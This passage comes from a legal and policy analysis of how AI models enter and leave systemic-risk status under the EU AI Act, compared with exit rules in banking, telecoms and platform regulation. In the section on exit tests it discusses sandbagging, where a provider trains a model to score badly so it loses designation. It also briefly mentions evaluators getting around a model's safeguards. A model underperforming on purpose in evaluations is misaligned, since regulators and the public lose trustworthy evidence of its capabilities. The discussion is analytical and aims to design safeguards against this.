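LIBOR, the London equivalent of Euribor, left the list in July 2021 because of Brexit. The list covers only benchmarks whose administrators are in the EU, and LIBOR's administrator was in London. The rate was still important when it was removed, as contracts worth trillions of euros depended on it.

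Once a benchmark leaves the list of critical benchmarks, the authority can no longer compel its administrator to keep publishing it for up to five years, a power that gives users time to change their contracts. The general rules may continue to apply, because the consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex also covers a lower category, "significant" benchmarks. A benchmark that had just fallen below the critical threshold would probably still qualify as significant.

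### Telecoms operators with market power

Under the European Electronic Communications Code, national telecoms regulators examine a whole market, such as wholesale access to broadband lines, and decide whether any operator has significant market power there, meaning that it can largely ignore its competitors and customers. The regulator can then control that operator's prices or require it to let competitors use its network. BEREC, the body that brings these regulators together, describes the purpose as preventing potential abuse of market power (BEREC, 2025).

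Article 67(5), reproduced in *Part II Networks*, requires a new analysis within five years of the previous measure. The regulator can carry out the analysis earlier, or exceptionally extend the deadline by up to a year if the Commission does not object.

If the analysis shows that the market no longer justifies regulation, Article 67(3) requires the regulator to withdraw the duties. The regulator must justify keeping them, and the operator does not have to prove that it has become weaker. The duties may be withdrawn even if the operator keeps a large market share, provided competitors now constrain it. This is close to the opposite of the DMA, under which Meta had to demonstrate a substantial change to end Marketplace's designation.

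The regulator must also give those affected by the withdrawal appropriate notice. A small internet provider may reach all its customers over the regulated operator's lines, so it needs time to negotiate a new contract or find another network. The Code does not fix the length of the notice, so the regulator has to balance a sustainable transition for these users against the aim of ending regulation as soon as it is unnecessary. Neither the DSA nor the DMA provides such a notice period for those who benefit from a designation.

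The Commission influences this process through its list of markets that may need regulation, which shrank from 18 in 2003 to two in 2020. Removing a market from the list does not itself release an operator, because the national regulator can keep regulating that market if it shows that local conditions require it. The whole procedure may change because the Commission has proposed a Digital Networks Act that would repeal the Code (European Commission, *Annex 11 to the Impact Assessment*, 2026).

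### Entry and exit periods compared

| Status | Entry | Exit | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant bank | One criterion met in one year | Normally three calendar years without meeting the relevant criteria | ECB, after a yearly review |
| Significant token | Three criteria met in the first report or in two consecutive ones | No separate waiting period; yearly reassessment | EBA |
| Critical technology supplier | Criteria met at an assessment | No stated period; yearly update | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
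| Critical benchmark | Conditions met when the Commission sets the list | No waiting period; review at least every two years | Commission |
| Telecoms operator with market power | Finding in a market analysis | New analysis, normally within five years, then notice | National regulator |
| Very large platform | One six-monthly user figure at the threshold | One uninterrupted year below it | Commission |
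| Gatekeeper | Three financial years for the full presumption | No waiting period; review at least every three years | Commission, on request or by itself |
| Global systemically important bank | One yearly score | One yearly score | National authority |

Only the ECB's rule and the DSA require a designated bank or service to stay below the threshold for a fixed period before its designation ends. Both rely on a figure that can fluctuate around the threshold, and under both, ending the designation moves supervisory work from a European authority to a national one. The bank or service is still supervised afterwards, so releasing it late adds some extra burden and releasing it early does not leave it unregulated. The same reasoning would support a waiting period for crypto-asset tokens, but MiCA does not have one.

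Telecoms law lets the regulator go up to five years without a new analysis, so an operator that loses its market power in the second year can keep its duties until the fifth if the regulator does not repeat the analysis sooner. Similarly, a benchmark that falls below every threshold may stay on the list for anywhere from about a month to almost two years, depending on when the next review is due.

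## How AI models gain and lose systemic-risk status under the AI Act

The AI Act has no scheduled review for systemic-risk models. A provider can ask the European Commission to reassess a model, but only if the Commission designated it by decision. Most systemic-risk models, however, have probably gained the status because their training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act does not specify how those models lose it.

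### Two ways in

A model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions in Article 51(1). Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Point (b) covers models whose capabilities or impact the Commission decides are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. The Commission appears not to have specified any benchmarks for point (a) so far, so classification depends almost entirely on that threshold.

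Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must include the main training run, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even discarded data, in a model's cumulative training computation. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned. The guidelines do not bind providers but set out how the Commission will apply the law.

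For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines offer an approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the threshold. If its provider later uses another 5 × 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 and the model enters the regime, perhaps months after its release. The guidelines also allow a 30 percent error in the estimate, so the original model could already have been above the threshold, at about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

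In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, even if it is sold under a new name. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Because a provider's versions count as one model, a provider whose latest version is among the best on the market can hardly argue that the model has fallen behind and should lose its systemic-risk status, although customers may still be using a much weaker version from the year before.

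Designation under point (b) is for models that the computation threshold misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Some of the criteria in Annex XIII describe how a provider built the model and can never change in its favour. Others can:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Can it improve the case for release if the model stays the same? |
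|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | No |
| Training computation, or its cost, duration or energy use | No |
| Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Yes, as the state of the art rises |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Perhaps, if better models make the results less remarkable |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Yes, if businesses leave |
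| Number of registered end users | Yes, if users leave |

An old model that many companies have built into their products could remain designated because of its reach, even if newer models outperform it. Conversely, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated, and a provider can increase both without much extra training.

The Commission can also designate a model that meets the test in point (a) but whose provider did not notify the Commission. *Recital 113*, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, extends this to models whose capabilities nobody had recognised before.

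### Notification and the chance to object

The two-week period for notifying the Commission also starts when a provider learns that a model will meet the requirement, which can happen before the model exists. Providers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission at that point if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. The notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it.

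Article 52(2) lets the provider argue "with its notification" that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk. The European Commission says the provider cannot rely on safeguards to show this, because a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still presents a risk that someone has to manage. The provider bears the burden of proof, and arguments against the presumption must "manifestly" call it into question, the same word used in the DMA's test for gatekeepers.

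The timing disadvantages the provider. It has to argue that its model poses no systemic risk when the model is new or does not yet exist, partly using forecasts of benchmark scores, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". A model trained with enough compute to cross the threshold will usually look strong in that comparison. A year later the provider would have real test results and stronger competing models to cite, but Article 52(2) does not provide a second opportunity to make the argument.

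The European Commission has softened this somewhat by accepting that it may consider information a provider submits after the notification, once that information becomes available. It bases this concession on the provider's right to good administration. The concession helps a provider whose first benchmark results arrive after training, but it is less clear whether it helps a provider that returns two years later because competitors have overtaken it.

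An objection does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects it, the model has had systemic-risk status since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the status ends only when the provider learns of the decision. Until then the provider carries the extra duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or the information turns out to have been wrong. The Commission can then reverse its acceptance. The guidelines contain no equivalent procedure for rejections, so a change of facts can restore the status more easily than it can remove it.

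Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. If this exception also covers notification, as it appears to, a provider could notify a model from early 2025 in the summer of 2027, and the European Commission would compare it with the best models of that summer. A competitor that released a model in September 2025 had to notify at once, so the Commission would compare that model with the best of 2025. The older model would therefore have a better chance of avoiding systemic-risk status. The Commission acknowledges that the transitional period may still cover versions released now, because later versions count as the same model.

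### Reassessment of a designated model

Article 52(5) contains the Act's only express exit procedure. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under paragraph 4 can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account and "may decide to reassess" whether the model still presents systemic risks under the Annex XIII criteria. If it keeps the designation after reassessment, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

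If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can request a reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission decides on 1 December to keep the designation, the provider can make another request from 1 June 2028. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so it may come later than December. If the Commission took about 14 months, as it did for Marketplace, the model would keep its status until November 2028, 20 months after designation, even if the provider made a justified request on the first possible day.

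The six-month wait is short by the standards of the DSA or banking supervision. It limits how often the Commission must handle requests but does not ensure that the change is lasting. If the six months had already passed, a provider whose model lost most of its users in August could apply in September, and the Commission would have to judge whether those users might return.

On its face, the word "may" in Article 52(5) leaves the Commission free to decline a request for reassessment. But under the general rule in *Inpesca*, an EU institution has to re-examine a final decision if the applicant presents substantial new facts. A provider could argue that Article 52(5) sets out how to make such a request without removing this duty. The Commission could answer that the legislators deliberately gave it a choice. No court has decided the point, but the provider's argument seems better, because a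 request that meets the strict conditions of paragraph 5 will nearly always contain substantial new facts, and it would be strange if the AI Act gave such a provider less protection than the general law does.

Nothing else in Article 52 ends a designation. It sets no expiry date, and the Commission has no duty to reassess a model unless the provider asks. Even DORA, which has only a minimal exit rule for technology suppliers, requires the list of critical suppliers to be updated every year.

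### The models that Article 52(5) leaves out

Whether a provider can request reassessment depends on how its model gained the status:

| Route | Is there a decision to reopen? | Reassessment under Article 52(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider notified the model and did not object | No | No |
| Provider objected and the Commission rejected the objection | Yes | No |
| Commission designated the model because its provider had not notified it | Yes | No |
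| Commission designated the model on the Annex XIII criteria | Yes | Yes, after six months |

The Commission reads the provision in the same narrow way. Its guidelines mention reassessment only for designations under paragraph 4. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists the documents providers should send to the AI Office, and the only requests listed are those "pursuant to Art 52(5)".

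If anything, models classified by a rough numerical proxy need a procedure for losing systemic-risk status more than models the Commission has studied individually, because the proxy is more likely to be wrong. Yet only the individually studied models have one. The legislators may have assumed that the Commission would raise the threshold as models improved, removing the status from older models in groups, or they may not have considered ageing models. They did not change the procedure when they amended the Act in 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and the European Commission's consolidated text of the same date marks no change in Article 52.

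The two conditions in Article 51(1) work independently. If the Commission designated a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and later ended the designation, the presumption would still apply to it. Ending a designation under Article 52(5) therefore fully removes systemic-risk status only for models below the compute threshold.

### Whether the status ends when a model falls behind

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but gives no date for the comparison. In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects a fixed level and expects the level to change as capabilities increase. When it assesses an objection, it compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It has not explained whether a model notified in 2025 must still match the most advanced models of 2026 to keep its status.

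The wording of Article 51(1) suggests that a model keeps systemic-risk status only while it has high-impact capabilities. The article uses the present tense "has", and systemic risk is by definition specific to such capabilities. The European Commission's explanations support this reading. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission told providers that the group of systemic-risk models may change over time, and elsewhere it has linked systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". If this is right, a model loses the status without any decision as soon as it no longer matches the most advanced models.

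That day is hard to identify because the Act does not define how many models are "the most advanced", or how far behind them a model has to be. A model might trail in mathematics and still lead in biology. The presumption also continues to apply, since the model's training computation has not fallen. A provider that decided for itself that the status had ended would risk a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is up to €600 million, so few providers will want to test this reading by stopping their risk assessments.

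The Act can also be read as keeping a model in the regime for as long as its computation exceeds the threshold, which in practice means permanently. Article 51(2) has no time limit. Article 52(2) allows a provider to object only when it submits its notification, and Article 52(5) shows that the legislators knew how to provide for a later exit when they wanted one. The Act's purpose arguably supports this reading too, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid does not lose that ability when a competitor releases a better one. Under Recital 114, providers should manage systemic risks along the model's "entire" lifecycle.

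But the presumption in Article 51(2) is evidence that a model meets the condition in point (a), not a separate condition. Recital 111 treats computation as an approximation of capabilities, and if that approximation could never be corrected, the relative definition would matter only on the day of notification. The recital on the lifecycle also settles little, because it describes what the provider of a systemic-risk model has to do, not how long the model remains one. The argument from purpose is the most serious, but it is an objection to the legislators' choice to define the status relative to the leading models rather than by dangerous abilities in absolute terms.

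A provider might also rely on Article 52(6), which requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and "keep that list up to date". This duty implies that the Commission must remove a model only once something else has ended its systemic-risk status, because the list records that status and does not confer it. The DSA imposes almost the same duty for its list of very large platforms, but it also has a separate paragraph setting out when a designation ends, which the AI Act lacks. The duty is still useful to a provider because it means that the Commission cannot treat its picture of the market in 2025 as permanent.

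The best reading is probably that the test is a current one, but that a model above 10^25 FLOP still counts as meeting it until the Commission accepts evidence to the contrary. This reading fits both the relative definition and the presumption. It also means that an outdated model stays in the regime indefinitely if the Commission does nothing, so it matters whether a provider can force the Commission to decide. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

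### Getting a decision without a procedure

The Commission could choose to release such a model from systemic-risk status. It has the power to accept an objection, and under the case law on repeal, an institution that can adopt a decision can in principle also revoke it. A provider that objected at notification and lost is in a fairly good position, because it has a reasoned decision and, after a few generations of better models, can claim substantial new facts and demand a re-examination under *Inpesca*.

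A provider that notified its model and accepted the status has nothing comparable. It can write to the Commission, but Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to rule on a late objection, and a court can find an unlawful failure to act only where there was a duty to act. The provider would have to argue that the duty follows from good administration or from the duty to keep the list up to date. So a provider that expects its model to age quickly has some reason to object at the outset, even if it expects to lose, to obtain a decision it can reopen later. This is a poor incentive because it produces weak objections that the Commission must answer with full reasons.

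The European Commission states in its answers to frequently asked questions that a decision on a provider's objection may take account of uncertainties in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. When rejecting an objection, the Commission could, for example, commit to reassessing the model once several competitors have clearly surpassed it on named benchmarks. The provider could then rely on a written test agreed in advance. However, the Commission does not have to include such conditions, and a provider that never objected would not receive any.

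### Changing the threshold

The Commission can release many models from systemic-risk status at once by raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It has to do this through a delegated act, which changes technical parts of a law under powers the legislators have given the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission "must" adjust the threshold when technology requires this. But the Commission judges when a change is needed, so a provider would struggle to show in court that the Commission had waited too long.

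Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts a new threshold. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If the Commission published a draft on 1 February and adopted it on 1 April, the new threshold could apply from early July, or from early October with an extension. Preparing the draft would take additional time. This process is slow compared with the pace of AI development, but faster than an ordinary amendment of the Act.

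If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It could still have them under point (a), but in practice its provider would be free of the extra duties, because the European Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to notify or comply unless it designates their model. The burden of proof would pass to the Commission. Models might be an exception if the Commission had already rejected their providers' objections, since those decisions would remain in force until it repealed them. A well-drafted delegated act would address this expressly.

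Raising the threshold removes models' systemic-risk status according to how much computation they used in training, which is only loosely related to how far they have fallen behind newer models. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, for example, an efficient 2026 model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP would lose the status even if it was clearly better than a wasteful 2025 model that kept it by having used 2 × 10^26. The Commission could designate the better model under the Annex XIII criteria, but it would need a separate decision for each such case.

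It is unclear whether the computation threshold should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements, which Article 51(3) mentions, let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Distillation, where a small model learns from a large one, has the same effect because the training of the large model does not count. But the leading developers use more computation with each generation, so a fixed threshold captures more and more models that are far behind the leaders. No single threshold can account for both trends. New benchmarks adopted under Article 51(3) could, and providers could also use them to show that a model had fallen behind. However, the power in Article 51(3) covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, so it could not be used to create a procedure for removing a model's systemic-risk status.

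The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated a pool of expert advisers from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six reports, including one on computation thresholds and others on how to categorise models. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently neither adopted a delegated act on the threshold nor published a draft of one.

### No published list so far

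The Commission has been able to rule on objections and designate models since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published a list of systemic-risk models or announced any designation or any answer to a request for reassessment. If it has designated no model on the Annex XIII criteria, nobody can yet use Article 52(5), the only exit procedure in the Act.

According to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published at the end of July, the scientific panel of 60 experts had only recently met for the first time, so its alerts could hardly have led to a designation much earlier. The release also announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of systemic-risk models.

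The Commission must know of many systemic-risk models, because providers have had to notify it of them since August 2025. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the providers of the most advanced models as its preferred tool, even now that it can impose fines (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It has also begun to use its formal powers. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned the safety, security and monitoring of models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they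 included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

Article 52(6) allows the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information in the list, and the Commission could hardly name a model that a company has notified but not yet announced. These concerns justify omitting or delaying some entries, but they do not justify publishing no list for models that have been on sale for a year. Without a list, companies that build products on a model cannot check whether it has systemic-risk status, and nobody outside the Commission can see whether any model has lost it.

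The Commission could close much of the gap without new legislation. It has committed to reviewing its guidelines as soon as practical experience, enforcement or market developments make this necessary. It could use that review to accept late objections from providers whose models have fallen behind the most advanced ones, and set itself a deadline for answering them. The change would not bind a court, but the Commission is the only authority that enforces these duties, so providers could rely on the change in most cases.

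## How quickly AI models fall behind and what can be measured again

A provider that wants its model released from designation has to show what has changed since notification. It cannot do this with training computation, which measures work already done and rises if the provider trains the model further. Users, turnover and bank balance sheets can fall, so an authority can measure them again and get a different result.

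Under a rule like the DSA's, which requires a year below the threshold, a model could therefore lose its designation only if the Commission raised the threshold. If it went from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 July 2027, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could lose its designation on 1 July 2028.

A corrected estimate can lower the figure for a model's training computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP. The developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's computation, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI assumed a higher figure because the model outperforms an earlier one that took 10^25 FLOP. Correcting the estimate to the developer's figure would show that the model had never been above the threshold, not that it had fallen behind newer models.

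### How many models are above the threshold

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. It searched benchmark leaderboards, the most downloaded large models, and recent releases from companies with enough hardware. Where possible, it calculated training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the chips and the training time. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, discusses the same two approaches and the difficulty of applying them to complex architectures.

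Many developers publish too little for either calculation, so Epoch AI often inferred computation from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily have taken 9 × 10^24 to train. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

The number has probably grown a good deal since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

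Even a tenfold increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^26 in January 2027 would cover roughly as many models as 10^25 did in mid-2025. The projection assumes that the computation in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 18 months. The uncertainty is large, with 10 models for 2027 in Epoch AI's conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

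A threshold that moved with the largest training run so far would capture a more stable number of models, which Kumar and Manning expect to be 14 to 16 a year. A model could then fall below the threshold without any change in its own figures, as a global bank can. But the rule would still rank models by training computation, which is a poor guide to capability across model generations.

Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, from August 2025, fixes the scale at 150 points:

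| Model | Released | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 and was trained with a fifth of the computation, yet of the two, only GPT-4 is above the AI Act's threshold.

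### How long a model stays among the best

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). As of July 2026, the second-longest lead was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on 31 March 2025 and led for 16 days. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz described it as a large leap over Gemini 4 Argon, which was then two weeks old.

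First place is too narrow a test, though, because a model just behind the leader is still one of the most advanced. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At this pace, a top-scoring model that was not updated would be 5 points behind after about four months, 10 after nine and 14 after a year. It could therefore leave the leading group in four months or in twelve, depending on how large a gap the Commission required.

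*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on its combined benchmark scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the tenth was roughly four months behind the first.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take about as long to catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months. Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their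 best models. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

This evidence suggests that a model released as the best in the world is likely to be clearly behind within a year. A provider could prove this with public data.

### Lower rank and lower danger

Proving that the model has become less dangerous is much harder. In the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, Phan and colleagues reported that the best model in early 2025 answered 8 percent of the questions correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable had tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The early leader is plainly far behind, but it can still do everything it could do in 2025.

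A trailing model can also do serious damage. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, matching the level that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

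Further training can make an old model more capable. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 on the general index. The May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, and Epoch AI estimates that it took only about 20 percent more computation in total than V3. That nine-point gain equals nearly eight months of progress at the frontier, and it cut the gap to the record-holder from about ten points to five. If the Commission had released V3 from designation for being ten points behind, it might have had to reconsider within half a year.

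A model can also improve without new training. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that models do better on benchmarks when they have more computation at run time and can reason for longer. A customer can pay for the extra computation, or connect the model to better tools, years after the provider has stopped developing it.

Systemic risk also depends on access. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists a model's distribution and the possibility of removing its safeguards among the factors that influence it. Suppose a company publishes the parameters of a two-year-old model because the model no longer earns much. Its rank stays low, but people the company used to refuse can now run it without safeguards.

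Society may, however, have become better at defending itself. According to Mondaq, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners partly to give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* makes a similar argument about the American lead over Chinese developers, which it puts at about seven months. If defenders use such a period to find and repair weaknesses, an old model will find fewer of them later.

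This is plausible, but neither article measures whether defences improved. The Firefox result shows one way they can fail, since the published repair gave the model its starting point. Progress is also likely to be uneven, because patching software reduces the harm from a model that is good at hacking but not from one that can help someone make a biological weapon.

A provider could argue instead that its old model no longer adds to the danger. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. An attacker who can run an equally capable model at home gains little from the old one. This would be a reasonable ground for releasing the old model from the stricter rules if the alternatives are as good at the dangerous tasks, but a general index cannot establish that they are. Applying the argument to every model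 in turn would also be risky, because the Commission could release each one on the ground that the others were available and end up with none under the stricter rules.

### What an exit test could measure

The Commission describes training computation as an imperfect proxy in its guidelines and allows for the use of a different measure, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out. An exit test could use benchmarks, a combined index, tests of dangerous capabilities or the number of users.

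Benchmark scores are easy to obtain, because providers publish them with each release and outside testers repeat many of the tests. But a law that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent in 2023. By 2024 four strong models were within four points of each other, too close for the test to separate them. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, neared the maximum even faster. The best models were at 96 to 97 percent by July 2026, less than two years after the first scores in the paper's series.

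A saturated benchmark would keep old models in the regime. No model can score above 100 percent, so an old model at 90 looks nearly as good as a new one at 97, even if the new one is far better at harder work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* discusses research that finds this kind of convergence between cheap and leading models on bounded measures. A new, difficult benchmark has the opposite effect. Even the best model scores only 43 to 64 percent on two harder successors to SWE-bench Verified, and an old model can score far lower. A provider seeking release would naturally choose the newest test available.

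The provider would also want a low score, whereas providers normally want high scores because customers compare them. A poor result for a current product would reduce sales, but a model that few people still buy has few sales to lose. The provider could test the model without tools or with little time to reason, or even train it to answer badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. It resembles year-end window dressing, in which banks temporarily shrink their balance sheets, except that the model's abilities do not shrink at all. To guard against sandbagging, the regulator would have to choose the test settings and have someone other than the provider run the test.

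A combined index is harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, and it stays useful longer because its operators can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run such indices, though neither organization is accountable to the Commission, and their results sometimes differ. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

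The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from 146 to 158, a range of 12 points, which is about as much as the frontier gains in ten months. The gap between two models can be measured more precisely because some of the uncertainty affects both scores in the same way. The average gap between open-weight and closed models, for example, was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. An exit test should therefore use the gap between a model and the current leaders, with its margin of error, rather than the model's score alone.

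*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Epoch AI's warning that its index may give a low overall score to a model built for a narrow field, even if the model is very capable in that field. This flaw is tolerable when the question is whether a model has lost rank, but it is serious if the regulator takes a low score as proof of safety, since a model could be mediocre at most things and excellent at breaking into computers. A provider can also keep a model out of the index by restricting access, because Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results.

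Dangerous-capability evaluations test directly whether a model can do harm. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Such a test saturates too, since every new model may soon pass it, but that matters less for an exit. The regulator needs to know whether the old model can carry out the attack, which doesn't depend on how many other models can. But the result depends on the tools and time the model has, so a retest should use the best tools available on the day.

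Underperformance is a bigger problem on tests of dangerous capabilities than on ordinary benchmarks. No customer chooses a model for its skill at attacking networks, so a provider loses nothing if its model fails. A model may also refuse a dangerous task that it could perform. Since safeguards do not count in the provider's favour, an evaluator would need a version of the model without them, and preferably the right to train it further to bring out hidden abilities.

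Evaluators do not always get enough access even to check a model's safeguards. The institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

The EU has only begun to build this capacity. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, the AI Act's scientific panel was still defining the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The AI Office could commission tests from such evaluators,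 but an exit rule that depended on them today would probably be slow.

Of the candidate measures, only the number of users works as it does under the DSA. It can fall, anyone with the data can recount it, and it never saturates. However, the provider would do the counting, with as much discretion as Stripchat and Zalando had, and could lower the number by moving customers to a newer model. For open-weight models, the count would mean little because people can copy and run them without telling anyone.

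User numbers are a useful measure of harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation or a fault that spreads to every product built on the model, but a poor measure of the harm one determined person could do. A model that can produce a working browser attack for $1,000 could be dangerous even with a single user.

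## The exit rules applied to one ageing AI model

An invented model makes the rules easier to compare. Its developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, three times the AI Act's threshold, and releases it on 1 January 2025. It scores 100 on a combined benchmark and stays at 100 because the developer never updates it. Competitors keep improving, so the best score on the market is:

best score = 100 + 40t

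where t is the number of years since the release. A model has the stricter status as long as it reaches at least 80 percent of the best score.

The model scores 100, so it falls below this line when the best score passes 125, because 100 is 80 percent of 125. At 40 points a year, the best score takes 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625 years, or 7.5 months, to rise those 25 points, and passes 125 in mid-August 2025. A rule with no delay would release the model that day. The model's score is 71 percent of the best score by the end of 2025 and 45 percent by the end of 2027.

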